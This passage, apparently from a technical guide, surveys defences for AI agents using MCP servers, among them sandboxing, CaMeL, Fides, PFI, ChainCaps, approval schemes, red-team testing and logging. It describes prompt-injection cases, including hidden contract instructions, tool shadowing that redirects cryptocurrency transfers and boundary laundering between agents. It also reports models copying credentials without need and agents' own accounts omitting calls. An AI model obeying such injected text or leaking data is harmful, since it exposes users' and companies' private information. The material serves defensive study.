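A firewall that checks only IP addresses is imprecise because many websites can share one address, so Wang and Zheng also let the operator restrict the website name, the page and the type of request. For encrypted traffic, the sandboxed program has to trust a certificate that lets a local proxy read its requests. Data can leak even when it goes to the correct destination, if the attacker has an account on the same service.

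Several AI laboratories had incidents in 2026 that began in test environments with misconfigured network limits. An operator should try to reach forbidden addresses from inside a sandbox before relying on it.

### AgentBound

Writing a policy for every server takes time, and the person who installs a server may not know what it needs. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to generate much of the policy from the server's code and enforce it without changing the server.

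In AgentBound, each server has a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. The researchers based these capabilities on Android's permissions. When the server starts, the user approves the details, such as which folder or web address it may use. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container with access to only the approved folders, network destinations and environment variables. If anything requests a permission outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the server.

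The researchers used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A server with unrestricted access to both could read any file and send it anywhere, so the choice of which folders and addresses it can use matters more than whether it has file and network access.

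The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 decisions by developers. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 did not respond. Of the other 25, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and 4 were still discussing it and were left out of the percentage.

In another test, the researchers compared generated manifests for 48 servers with ones they had written themselves. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of individual capabilities, but this figure overstates how well they matched because few servers need most of the capabilities on the list. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities missing from the generated manifests, which would more likely break a server than give it too much access.

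To test the protection, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server designed to steal a private key. Without a sandbox, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

They also tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight servers, stopped some of the attacks on one, and failed on five. For example, it stopped servers that secretly contacted a new address, but it didn't stop a database injection, because the server had permission to use that database.

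The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup time, depending on the server and computer. After startup, each operation took less than a millisecond longer on average.

AgentBound installs the server's package before it applies the network limits, so a hostile installation script could send out any data already in the container. A company can avoid this by building and checking the image in advance, without real data or secrets, as the Docker command for the file server assumes.

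### Attacks that pass through the sandbox

AgentBound's failures included a shadowing attack like the one that redirected email. A time server's tool description included an instruction to redirect another server's cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address. Running the time server in a virtual machine would not have stopped the attack, because the server did not have to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden network address.

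The office assistant's file server has the same limitation, even when it works as intended and runs under the strict policy above. Suppose a supplier's contract contains hidden instructions for the model to look up other customers and include them in its reply. The manager asks the private agent to read the contract and draft an answer. The file server returns the document, and the model then queries the database server and puts customer names and contract dates in the draft. The supplier receives them if the manager sends the draft without noticing.

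Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limit in their design. Sandlock can run each stage of a task in a separate sandbox, so the stage that reads strangers' text has no network access. However, it restricts only what each stage can do, so a compromised stage can still influence the next one through the data it passes on.

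## Controlling the data that passes between servers

To keep other customers' names out of the reply to the supplier, the host needs a record of where the draft's contents came from and who may receive them. Information-flow control provides this record. Denning described the method mathematically in 1976, and several research groups have recently adapted it to language-model agents.

### Labels and how they spread

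A value gets a label when it enters the system. Any value derived from it inherits the label's restrictions. A sink, meaning a call with an outside effect, checks the labels before it acts.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a value. An integrity label marks the value as untrusted if an attacker could have written it, and otherwise as trusted. The label of a value derived from two others is their join, written ⊔:

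- {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}, because only Ben and Carla may read both values.
- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, because an attacker may have influenced the result.

In the supplier example, the company's staff and the supplier may read the contract, but only staff may read the customer records. Only staff may therefore read a draft that uses both. If the assistant tried to send the draft to the supplier, the check would block the message, whether a hidden instruction or a mistake had put customer names in the draft.

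Costa and colleagues get most of their protection from two policies. One allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy limits what a call can reveal, though an injected instruction can still cause the call.

Labels are harder to use with a language model than with ordinary code, where a programmer can trace which variables go into a result. A model computes its output from its whole context, so the safe assumption is that everything it writes inherits every label in that context. Once the office assistant has read one email from a stranger, all its later calls count as untrusted, and the policies block most of its useful work.

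CaMeL, Fides and Prompt Flow Integrity, three designs from 2025, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. They resemble the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model chooses the calls but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no privileged tools.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, comes from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explain how it works:

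1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the plan needs someone to read a result, for example to summarise it, the interpreter gives it to the quarantined model.
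4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to derived values.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags of the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

If the sales manager asked for the customers whose contracts end this month and wanted a colleague to receive the list, the plan might be:

```
rows  = query_contracts(first="2026-10-01", last="2026-10-31")
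names = quarantined_model("List the customer names", rows)
send_message(to="colleague@company.example", body=names)
```

If a customer types an instruction into the name field, the quarantined model may follow it and produce a false list. The model can't add a recipient or call another tool, because the program was complete before any model read the field. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the list is empty, tell the manager", hostile data can still influence which branch it takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.

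The fixed plan also limits what CaMeL can do. It can't handle "deal with the requests in this morning's mail" unless the privileged model's plan includes a branch for each kind of request. The model also needs the format of every tool's results in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's dynamic features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs.

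CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) later tested it on newly generated attack cases, where it cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a defence without CaMeL's guarantees, allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept completion at 90%. The rates in this later test are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in attack success between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be only two attacks.

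*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's own task. CaMeL kept attack success below 2%, but the agents seem to have completed only about 13% of tasks even without an attack.

A partial copy of CaMeL may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) kept the idea of a policy fixed by the user's request but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The resulting check on shell commands hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. The researchers claim this only for their own adaptation.

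CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial tasks that an orchestrator divided among specialised agents. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Instructions that cross between CaMeL agents

The same study found that several agents can be unsafe together even if each one runs CaMeL. The researchers asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator fetched the data through a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. A database entry contained an instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

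The database agent and the orchestrator kept the entry in variables, and their plans did not change. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next.

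The multi-CaMeL design splits each request into two parts. The instruction part may not contain anything derived from a tool's result. Such data travels separately as variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. This is a practical way to build the narrow handover that separate agents need.

On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

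GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the attack rates show little about whether CaMeL protects it. The researchers warn that this resistance may reflect the attacks in the collection, since adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model in a separate large-scale test. They also ran CaMeL without data policies, so the experiments tested the fixed plan but not the checks on where data may go.

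### Fides

Fides, from Microsoft, lets the model choose its next step after each result. Costa and colleagues describe the process:

1. A wrapper around each tool labels the separate fields of its result.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the label of the context, Fides stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable.
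4. The model can also open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later calls.
5. Before each call, Fides checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

A quarantined model can also give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Suppose the user wants the assistant to create a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. The planning model needs to know only whether the email asks for one. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The operator may therefore let the answer influence a consequential call but stop free text from the same email from doing so.

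The first test used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with the attack that had worked best against that model. After correcting the benchmark's scoring by hand, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an agent without protection. Fides allowed 21 when the researchers switched off the policy checks, because the model could still open a variable and follow the text inside it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. An ordinary agent with labels and the same checks also allowed none, so the variables mainly help the agent complete more of its tasks while the checks are on.

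| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On a simple average, the ordinary agent scored 84% without the checks and 42% with them, while Fides scored 50%. Fides therefore recovered about 8 of the 42 points lost to the checks. With o1, an early reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, partly because o1 handled the variables better.

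Some of the loss is intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which the policy exists to prevent. In another task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden in a variable, so the model judged by the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no policy, but it shows that an agent may act on less information than the user expects.

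No attack succeeded against Fides, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, and if it marks a field as trusted by mistake, an instruction in that field can pass every check. Fides also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't address tool poisoning. It controls only the data in the calls, so someone who can observe which calls the agent makes may still infer something about the private data behind them.

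Fides can use many tokens because it calls the planning model after every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for Fides.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, combine labels with the narrow credentials that least privilege requires. Their system, PFI, divides the work between two agents:

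1. A trusted agent receives the user's request and holds tokens for all the user's tools.
2. When a tool returns untrusted data, PFI replaces the data with an identifier such as `#DATA0`.
3. The trusted agent can use the identifier in a call, and PFI inserts the real data just before sending it.
4. If someone has to read the data, the trusted agent asks an untrusted agent, which has a fresh context and few or no permissions. PFI replaces its answer with an identifier too.
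5. PFI alerts the user if untrusted data is about to enter a privileged call or the final answer, or if the trusted agent wants to follow it as an instruction. The alert includes the data and its source.

The alerts also cover false information that contains no instruction. If the user asks the agent to email a summary of the news and one article contains a phishing link, the link can reach the recipient without a hidden command.

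In Kim and colleagues' main comparison on AgentDojo, an unprotected agent completed 81% of tasks, but only 12% without an attack also succeeding. With PFI, the agent completed 62%, and no attack succeeded. Across four models, PFI raised the share of tasks completed safely from 28% to 56%. However, they counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI warned the user, which assumes that the user refuses every attack.

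About three quarters of the tasks that PFI lost failed because the trusted agent misused the identifiers or wrote poor questions for the untrusted agent. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. PFI took 63% longer than the unprotected agent and used 91% more tokens. On file-management tasks, it took more than three times as long.

A user can tell PFI to trust a source once, always or never. Choosing "always" is risky for the office assistant's mailbox because anyone can send email to it.

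### ChainCaps and permission laundering

A list of permitted readers doesn't cover every restriction a company may want, such as letting a program display a document but not save it, or save it only in one folder. ChainCaps, by Jiang and colleagues, therefore gives each value a budget, which is the set of destinations, or sinks, that the value may still reach. It aims to prevent what they call permission laundering, in which a restricted value reaches a forbidden sink through a series of calls that are each allowed.

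Each entry in a budget consists of an operation and a scope, such as writing files in `/reports`. Permission for a folder includes its subfolders. Someone has to write a manifest for each tool, giving the starting budget of any data the tool brings in, the sinks it can use, and an upper limit on the budget of its output.

The transfer rule sets the budget of a new value. If tool *t* produces *y* from the values *x₁* to *xₖ*, then

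B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x₁*) ∩ … ∩ B(*xₖ*)

Here B is a value's budget, Pass(*t*) is the tool's own limit, and ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common.

The sink rule decides whether a call may go ahead. Let Req(*t*, *a*) be the permission that tool *t* needs for the arguments *a*, and D(*a*) all the values that contributed to those arguments. ChainCaps allows the call only if

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ B(*x*) for every *x* in D(*a*)

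When the agent summarises salaries with outside material, the rules apply together. The company allows the salaries to be displayed but not sent, while public news may be displayed or sent. The summarising tool adds no limit of its own.

| Step | Budget or decision |
|---|---|
| Read the salary spreadsheet | {display} |
| Fetch the news | {display, send} |
| Summarise both | {display} ∩ {display, send} = {display} |
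| Show the summary to the user | Allowed |
| Send the summary out | Blocked |

Each step keeps only the permissions that all its inputs share, so rewording the summary or saving it and reading it back can't add a permission, as long as ChainCaps can follow the data. ChainCaps therefore allows a value to be sent only if every source that contributed to it had permission to be sent from the start. The one exception is a signed, single-use token that releases a particular value for a particular call.

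ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the host and the MCP servers, so it works with existing models and servers. It adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Because the proxy cannot observe how the model uses its context, it keeps one budget for the whole context, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. It applies this budget to everything the model writes. After the model has read the salaries, the proxy therefore blocks even a message that contains only public news.

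This caution caused false alarms in 45% of a set of hard but harmless tasks. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced the rate to 20%. The host should clear the conversation at the same time, because otherwise the model could copy a salary from the earlier task after the proxy had dropped the restriction.

### Test results for ChainCaps

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, of which 56 contained attacks and 26 were harmless. Each model attempted each task three times, with and without ChainCaps.

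| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The proxy reduces the number of completed tasks much less than CaMeL, Fides or PFI does, but the tests are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues wrote the tasks to test dangerous combinations, and expert-written manifests described the tools. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved actions the proxy couldn't fully track, such as writing a script that ran later or passing data between programs inside a shell.

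The quality of the manifests mattered more than the choice of model. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked 100% of attacks with expert manifests, 90.9% with manifests written from a checklist, and 27.3% with naive ones. The naive manifests also stopped half the harmless tasks. Judging by the percentages, the test may have included as few as 11 attacks, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss. A company is unlikely to match the results in the table unless it has someone who understands each tool's effects.

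Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against simplified versions of Fides and PFI. With GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the recorded attacks, simplified Fides 16.1%, and simplified PFI 10.1%. The comparison is unfair to Fides because the simplified version gives each value a single level of secrecy, whereas the real system can use sets of permitted readers and intersect them much as ChainCaps intersects budgets. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that richer labels can express many such policies and that their replay doesn't rank complete systems.

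### Honest servers and visible data

ChainCaps assumes that the manifests are correct, the servers are honest and the proxy can observe the data moving. If one tool reads a file and emails it in a single call, the proxy cannot check the data between the read and the send. Separate tools for reading and sending make the movement visible to the proxy, even if both are on one server.

A hostile server can also act in ways its manifest does not declare. The postmark-mcp package would have passed the sink rule because it added its secret copy only after the call had left the host. ChainCaps therefore addresses dangerous combinations of tools that behave as declared, and it does not replace vetting servers.

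A company can still use budgets to limit the data an outside server receives. If the manifest treats every call to the hobbyist's recipe server as sending data out, the proxy will block any that contain customer records, whatever the server's tool description contains. This works only if the data has a correct budget and the company writes the manifest itself.

### Filtering data before the model reads it

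The host has less to track if private data never enters the context. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places a checkpoint between the agent and the system that holds the data. The checkpoint can narrow a query before it goes out and remove records or fields from the answer. The data's owner sets the maximum access, which an agent's developer can reduce but not extend.

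In 3,621 trials with simulated business systems, the researchers counted a failure when protected data reached the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took place. The failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled a smaller share of requests, 60.9% compared with 79.1%, although some of the lost answers had depended on data the agent should not have had. The researchers work for Redpanda, which uses a version of the system in production.

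A clever query can still reveal protected information after filtering. In four trials, the agent worked out an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another, it learned protected information from the number of rows left after filtering. The office assistant's view of current contracts has the same weakness if the model can count the customers who meet a condition it isn't supposed to check.

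### Asking the user instead

Asking the user for approval each time data passes between servers requires no labels or manifests. It roughly halved the success rate of attacks in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, but that result depends on users continuing to read the requests.

Calls between servers are also a poor guide to when to ask the user. Kim and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which warns the user when an agent makes an unplanned call from one application to another. It gave only 4 warnings across all the AgentDojo tasks, but attacks succeeded in 72% of the tasks. Many attacks stayed inside one application or used false information in a planned call. Asking the user before every tool call took 399 questions, or 4.11 per task. PFI took 144, or 1.49 per task, because it asked only when untrusted data was about to be used in a privileged way.

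*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that researchers have judged labels too harshly. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that could not ask a person for help with an unprotected one that needed no permission. Many real products, however, require approval before any consequential call, so the paper counts the approvals each agent would need. It also introduces Prudentia, a version of Fides in which the model is given the policies and can take them into account when planning. The table gives the results for o3-mini on AgentDojo.

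| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The last approval figure follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction. Newer models don't necessarily need fewer approvals. With o4-mini, Fides needed 36.8 approvals, while Prudentia needed 19.2 and completed slightly fewer tasks.

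Prudentia can also ask the user to confirm that an email is trustworthy, instead of asking about each action. If the email lists ten jobs that the user wants done, the agent can then do them all after one answer instead of ten. That answer matters more, however, because any instruction the user overlooked in the email would also count as trusted. For the office assistant, confirming the source as a whole makes sense for a short note from a known colleague, and less so for a long document with attachments.

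Labels don't remove every need for human approval. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a model can misunderstand a request or invent a fact without breaking any rule about data. A company may still want a person to check a large payment or a message to an important customer.

With labels, the office assistant could again send the contract list straight to a colleague at the sales manager's request, which the split into two agents had prevented. The database and the message tool could share a context if the host let customer records go only to staff and required the manager's approval for any other recipient. If customers can type comments into the database, the host also needs the rule about trusted decisions, because a fraudulent payment request contains no private data and would pass the check on recipients.

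## Testing the boundaries and monitoring them in use

One mislabelled field or forgotten shared folder can undo a control without causing a visible error. The company should therefore attack a copy of the office assistant before employees start using it, and again after each change of model, host or server. The copy needs its own accounts and invented mail, files and customer records, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

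### Treating each server as hostile

The tester first plants a different marker in each source of private data. A marker is an invented value that exists nowhere else, such as an unusual customer name. If a marker turns up in a call to another server, the tester knows which source it came from.

A tester doesn't need a model to check limits that ordinary code enforces. They can write a forbidden call by hand, such as a web request from the private agent, and pass it to the host as if the model had written it. The host should refuse every time, so if even one call gets through, there is a fault to fix.

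The remaining tests need the model:

1. Replace one server with a test version that offers the same tools but returns whatever descriptions, results and errors the tester chooses.
2. Give the agent an ordinary task while the attack text is in place.
3. Record the arguments of every call, all outgoing network traffic, and anything written where outsiders can read it.
4. Restore the copy to its original state and try the next attack.
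5. Repeat with each of the other servers, and run every task without an attack for comparison.

| Hostile server | What to look for | What the two-agent design should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Markers from the files or database in calls to the mail server | Possible, because the three share a context |
| Files | Markers from mail or the database in calls to the file server | Possible, but the server has no network connection |
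| Database | Markers from mail or the files in queries | Possible, for the same reason as with mail |
| Web fetch | Any private marker, or a message the user did not request | No private markers, but unwanted messages are possible |
| Send message | Any private marker, or a web request the user did not make | No private markers, but unwanted requests are possible |

The tester should judge success from these records, because the agent's own account may leave out a call. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark that places a malicious server with 32 poisoned tools beside legitimate ones, measures success from file changes and logs, which a person then checks. Searching for exact markers still misses paraphrased data. In *MCPHunt*, a language model reviewed 150 runs in which the search had found nothing and flagged 8% for disclosing sensitive information.

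### Running the same attacks with one server

To measure the effect of dividing the tools among servers, the tester repeats the attacks with all five tools in one server. The tools, model and tasks must stay the same, unlike in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, which added tools along with servers.

To measure the effect of a second context separately from the effect of more servers, the tester tries four arrangements: one server or five, each with one context or two.

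If the attacker controls only text, the number of servers should make little difference within the same context. A large difference would suggest that something else changed, such as the tools' names. The tester should also simulate a break-in by running a program inside one server's process and trying to read the other tools' passwords. Five properly isolated servers should protect these passwords much better than one.

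### Four measures to report together

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Attempts that reached the attacker's goal, divided by all valid attempts |
| Benign completion | Harmless tasks completed correctly, divided by all harmless tasks |
| False blocks | Harmless tasks in which a control refused a necessary call, divided by all harmless tasks |
| User prompts per task | Requests for approval during harmless tasks, divided by the number of tasks |

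Any one of these measures can mislead without the others. A host that refuses every call allows no successful attacks but also completes no tasks. A host that asks the user to approve every call can avoid false blocks while training users to click "Allow". If an attack stops at an approval prompt, the tester should count it separately from blocked attacks unless a real user refused the call.

An attempt is valid only if the attack could have worked. If the attack fails because the test server crashed or a file was missing, the tester learns nothing about the defence.

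### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the true success rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 attempts, this is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer for large tests.

| Attempts without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
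|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A 3% attack success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Running one attack text 100 times measures only how consistently the model responds to that text, because the runs aren't independent samples of what an attacker might write. The tester needs to vary the wording, the task and where the text appears, and should report how many variations of each they used.

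A tester comparing two arrangements should run every attack in both and compare the results in pairs. MCPHunt used this method to test a guard that removed planted credentials from outgoing calls. In 39 pairs of runs, the share with a leak fell from 79.5% without the guard to 51.3% with it. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from about 11 to 49 percentage points, so the guard probably helped, but the test was too small to show how much.

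### MCPSecBench

Published benchmarks provide ready-made attacks, but their scores cannot replace a test of the company's own system. The benchmark *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested 17 types of attack on three platforms, with 15 attempts for each. The table shows the success rates for six of these attack types without added defences.

| Attack | Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | Cursor 2.3.29 |
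|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious text in the prompt | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Malicious text in outside data | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Changed tool after approval | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Data theft by a server | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 refused none of those 15 attempts, so under the benchmark's definitions all of them failed for technical reasons, and its 0% is not evidence of resistance. Claude's 0% is more meaningful because Claude refused all 15, but its true rate could still be as high as 18%.

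Some of the 100% results are weak evidence about a typical deployment. For example, one attack used a client with a known flaw, so its success mainly confirms that the flaw can be exploited.

On average, two added defences blocked only 17.9% and 28.9% of the attacks they were tested on. Yang and colleagues did not report how many harmless tasks the agents completed with these defences, so their results do not show how much usefulness the agents lost. The models date from 2025 and their makers have released newer ones, so the rates may no longer hold.

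### MCPHunt and other benchmarks

MCPHunt involves no attacker, and all its servers are trusted. The table shows how often each model copied a planted credential when the task did not require it.

| Model | Runs completed | Credential copied without need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.1% | 36.5% |
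| MiniMax M2.7 | 92.2% | 41.3% |

These models are newer than those in MCPSecBench. The model that completed the most tasks also leaked the most, which is another reason to report both measures. These leaks happened without an attack, so the office assistant's tester needs the runs without attack text to measure the leakage the hostile server added.

Leakage also depended on the route the data took. When GPT-5.4 copied material from a web browser into local storage, it copied a credential too in 74.4% of runs, a figure that includes tasks requiring a full copy. In tasks where the agent merely worked near a secret, it leaked none in 39 runs, though MCPHunt's confidence interval extends to 9%.

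In a separate experiment, detailed instructions about what to leave out cut GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9% to 0.3%, with no clear drop in completed tasks. The instructions helped other models less. MiniMax M2.7's overall leak rate, which includes required copies, fell only from 50.9% to 26.9%. A company that relies on such instructions needs to retest them whenever it changes the model.

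Other collections focus on hostile text. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, MCPTox contains 1,312 tool-poisoning cases for 45 real servers, and MCP-SafetyBench covers 20 types of attack. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) found that combining attack methods did not always raise the success rate, possibly because a longer attack has more steps that can fail. Neither MCPSecBench nor MCPHunt compares tools on one server with the same tools split across several, so the company has to make that comparison itself.

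### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers deliberately allowed the attacker large resources, so the result shows what a determined attacker can do and doesn't predict how often an average one will succeed.

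In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method that needed far fewer resources. A language model revised each attack over six rounds, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. PIGuard and a similar filter also cut the completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half, partly because they removed text the agent needed.

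Defences that limit what the agent may do resisted attacks better. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are more dangerous. With PIGuard in place, the revised attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases when the user let outside content determine the action, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. The office assistant's test should therefore include requests such as "deal with this morning's mail" as well as precise questions about contracts.

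Newer models resist prompt injection better, but repeated attempts can still succeed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 scenarios in which an attacker used text returned by one group of tools to try to trigger a call to an unrelated tool. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attack written by Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed.

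| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

A scenario counted as lost if one attempt succeeded, so these figures are not success rates per attempt. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences and chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals. The models might have refused obviously harmful actions more often.

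The results also depended on the strength of the attacking model. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. A test report should therefore state which model generated the attacks and how many attempts it had. The company should repeat the test when a stronger attacking model becomes available, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

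### What to log at each call

Testing covers only the attacks someone thought of, so the company also needs records from everyday use. *MCP08:2025*, an entry in the software security foundation OWASP's list of MCP risks, warns that an unmonitored agent could leak data for weeks before anyone notices. According to *OWASP Has Mapped MCP Risk. Enterprises Still Have to Govern It*, a summary by the vendor Obot, the NSA found that audit logging was often missing or reduced to basic operating figures.

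The host should keep the main log, since a server or gateway handles only some of the calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last programmable control point before a tool call. An entry for the sales manager's question might look like this:

```
time:             2026-10-14 09:12:07 UTC
user, task:       sales manager, conversation 4471
trace:            identifier shared by all calls in this task
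server:           database, approved image digest
tool:             query_contracts, hash of current definition
arguments:        first=2026-10-01, last=2026-10-31
already read:     user's request only
decision:         allowed by read-only rule, no user prompt
result:           23 rows, no error
```

The "already read" field lists the sources that were in the model's context when it wrote the tool call. Without it, an investigator may find a strange message but not the email that prompted it.

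The trace identifier links the host's entry to the entries in the gateway and the server. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documented standard fields for this, based on OpenTelemetry, a common system for collecting such records. It also deprecated MCP's own logging feature, and the Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to use OpenTelemetry or a program's standard error output instead.

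The company should also record logins, consent decisions, newly connected servers and changes to tool definitions. Metere uses a hash-chained log to record each decision to admit a server. Every entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system.

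A log of arguments and results can accumulate private data. The host should leave out tokens and state handles, mask sensitive fields, and delete old entries on a schedule. Log entries can also contain an attacker's text, so an agent that reads them needs the same restrictions as one that reads email from strangers.

### Signs that data has crossed a boundary

| Sign | Example | Possible harmless explanation |
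|---|---|---|
| An unexpected second server | A question about contracts leads to a call to the mail server | The customer's answer was in an email |
| A changed description or a duplicate tool name | The recipe server adds a tool named like the message tool | A routine update |
| Data in arguments that do not need it | A web address contains a customer's name | The user asked about that customer |
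| A new destination | The agent sends a message to an unfamiliar domain | A new supplier |
| A planted marker in a call | An invented customer's name appears in a message | An export of the whole customer list |

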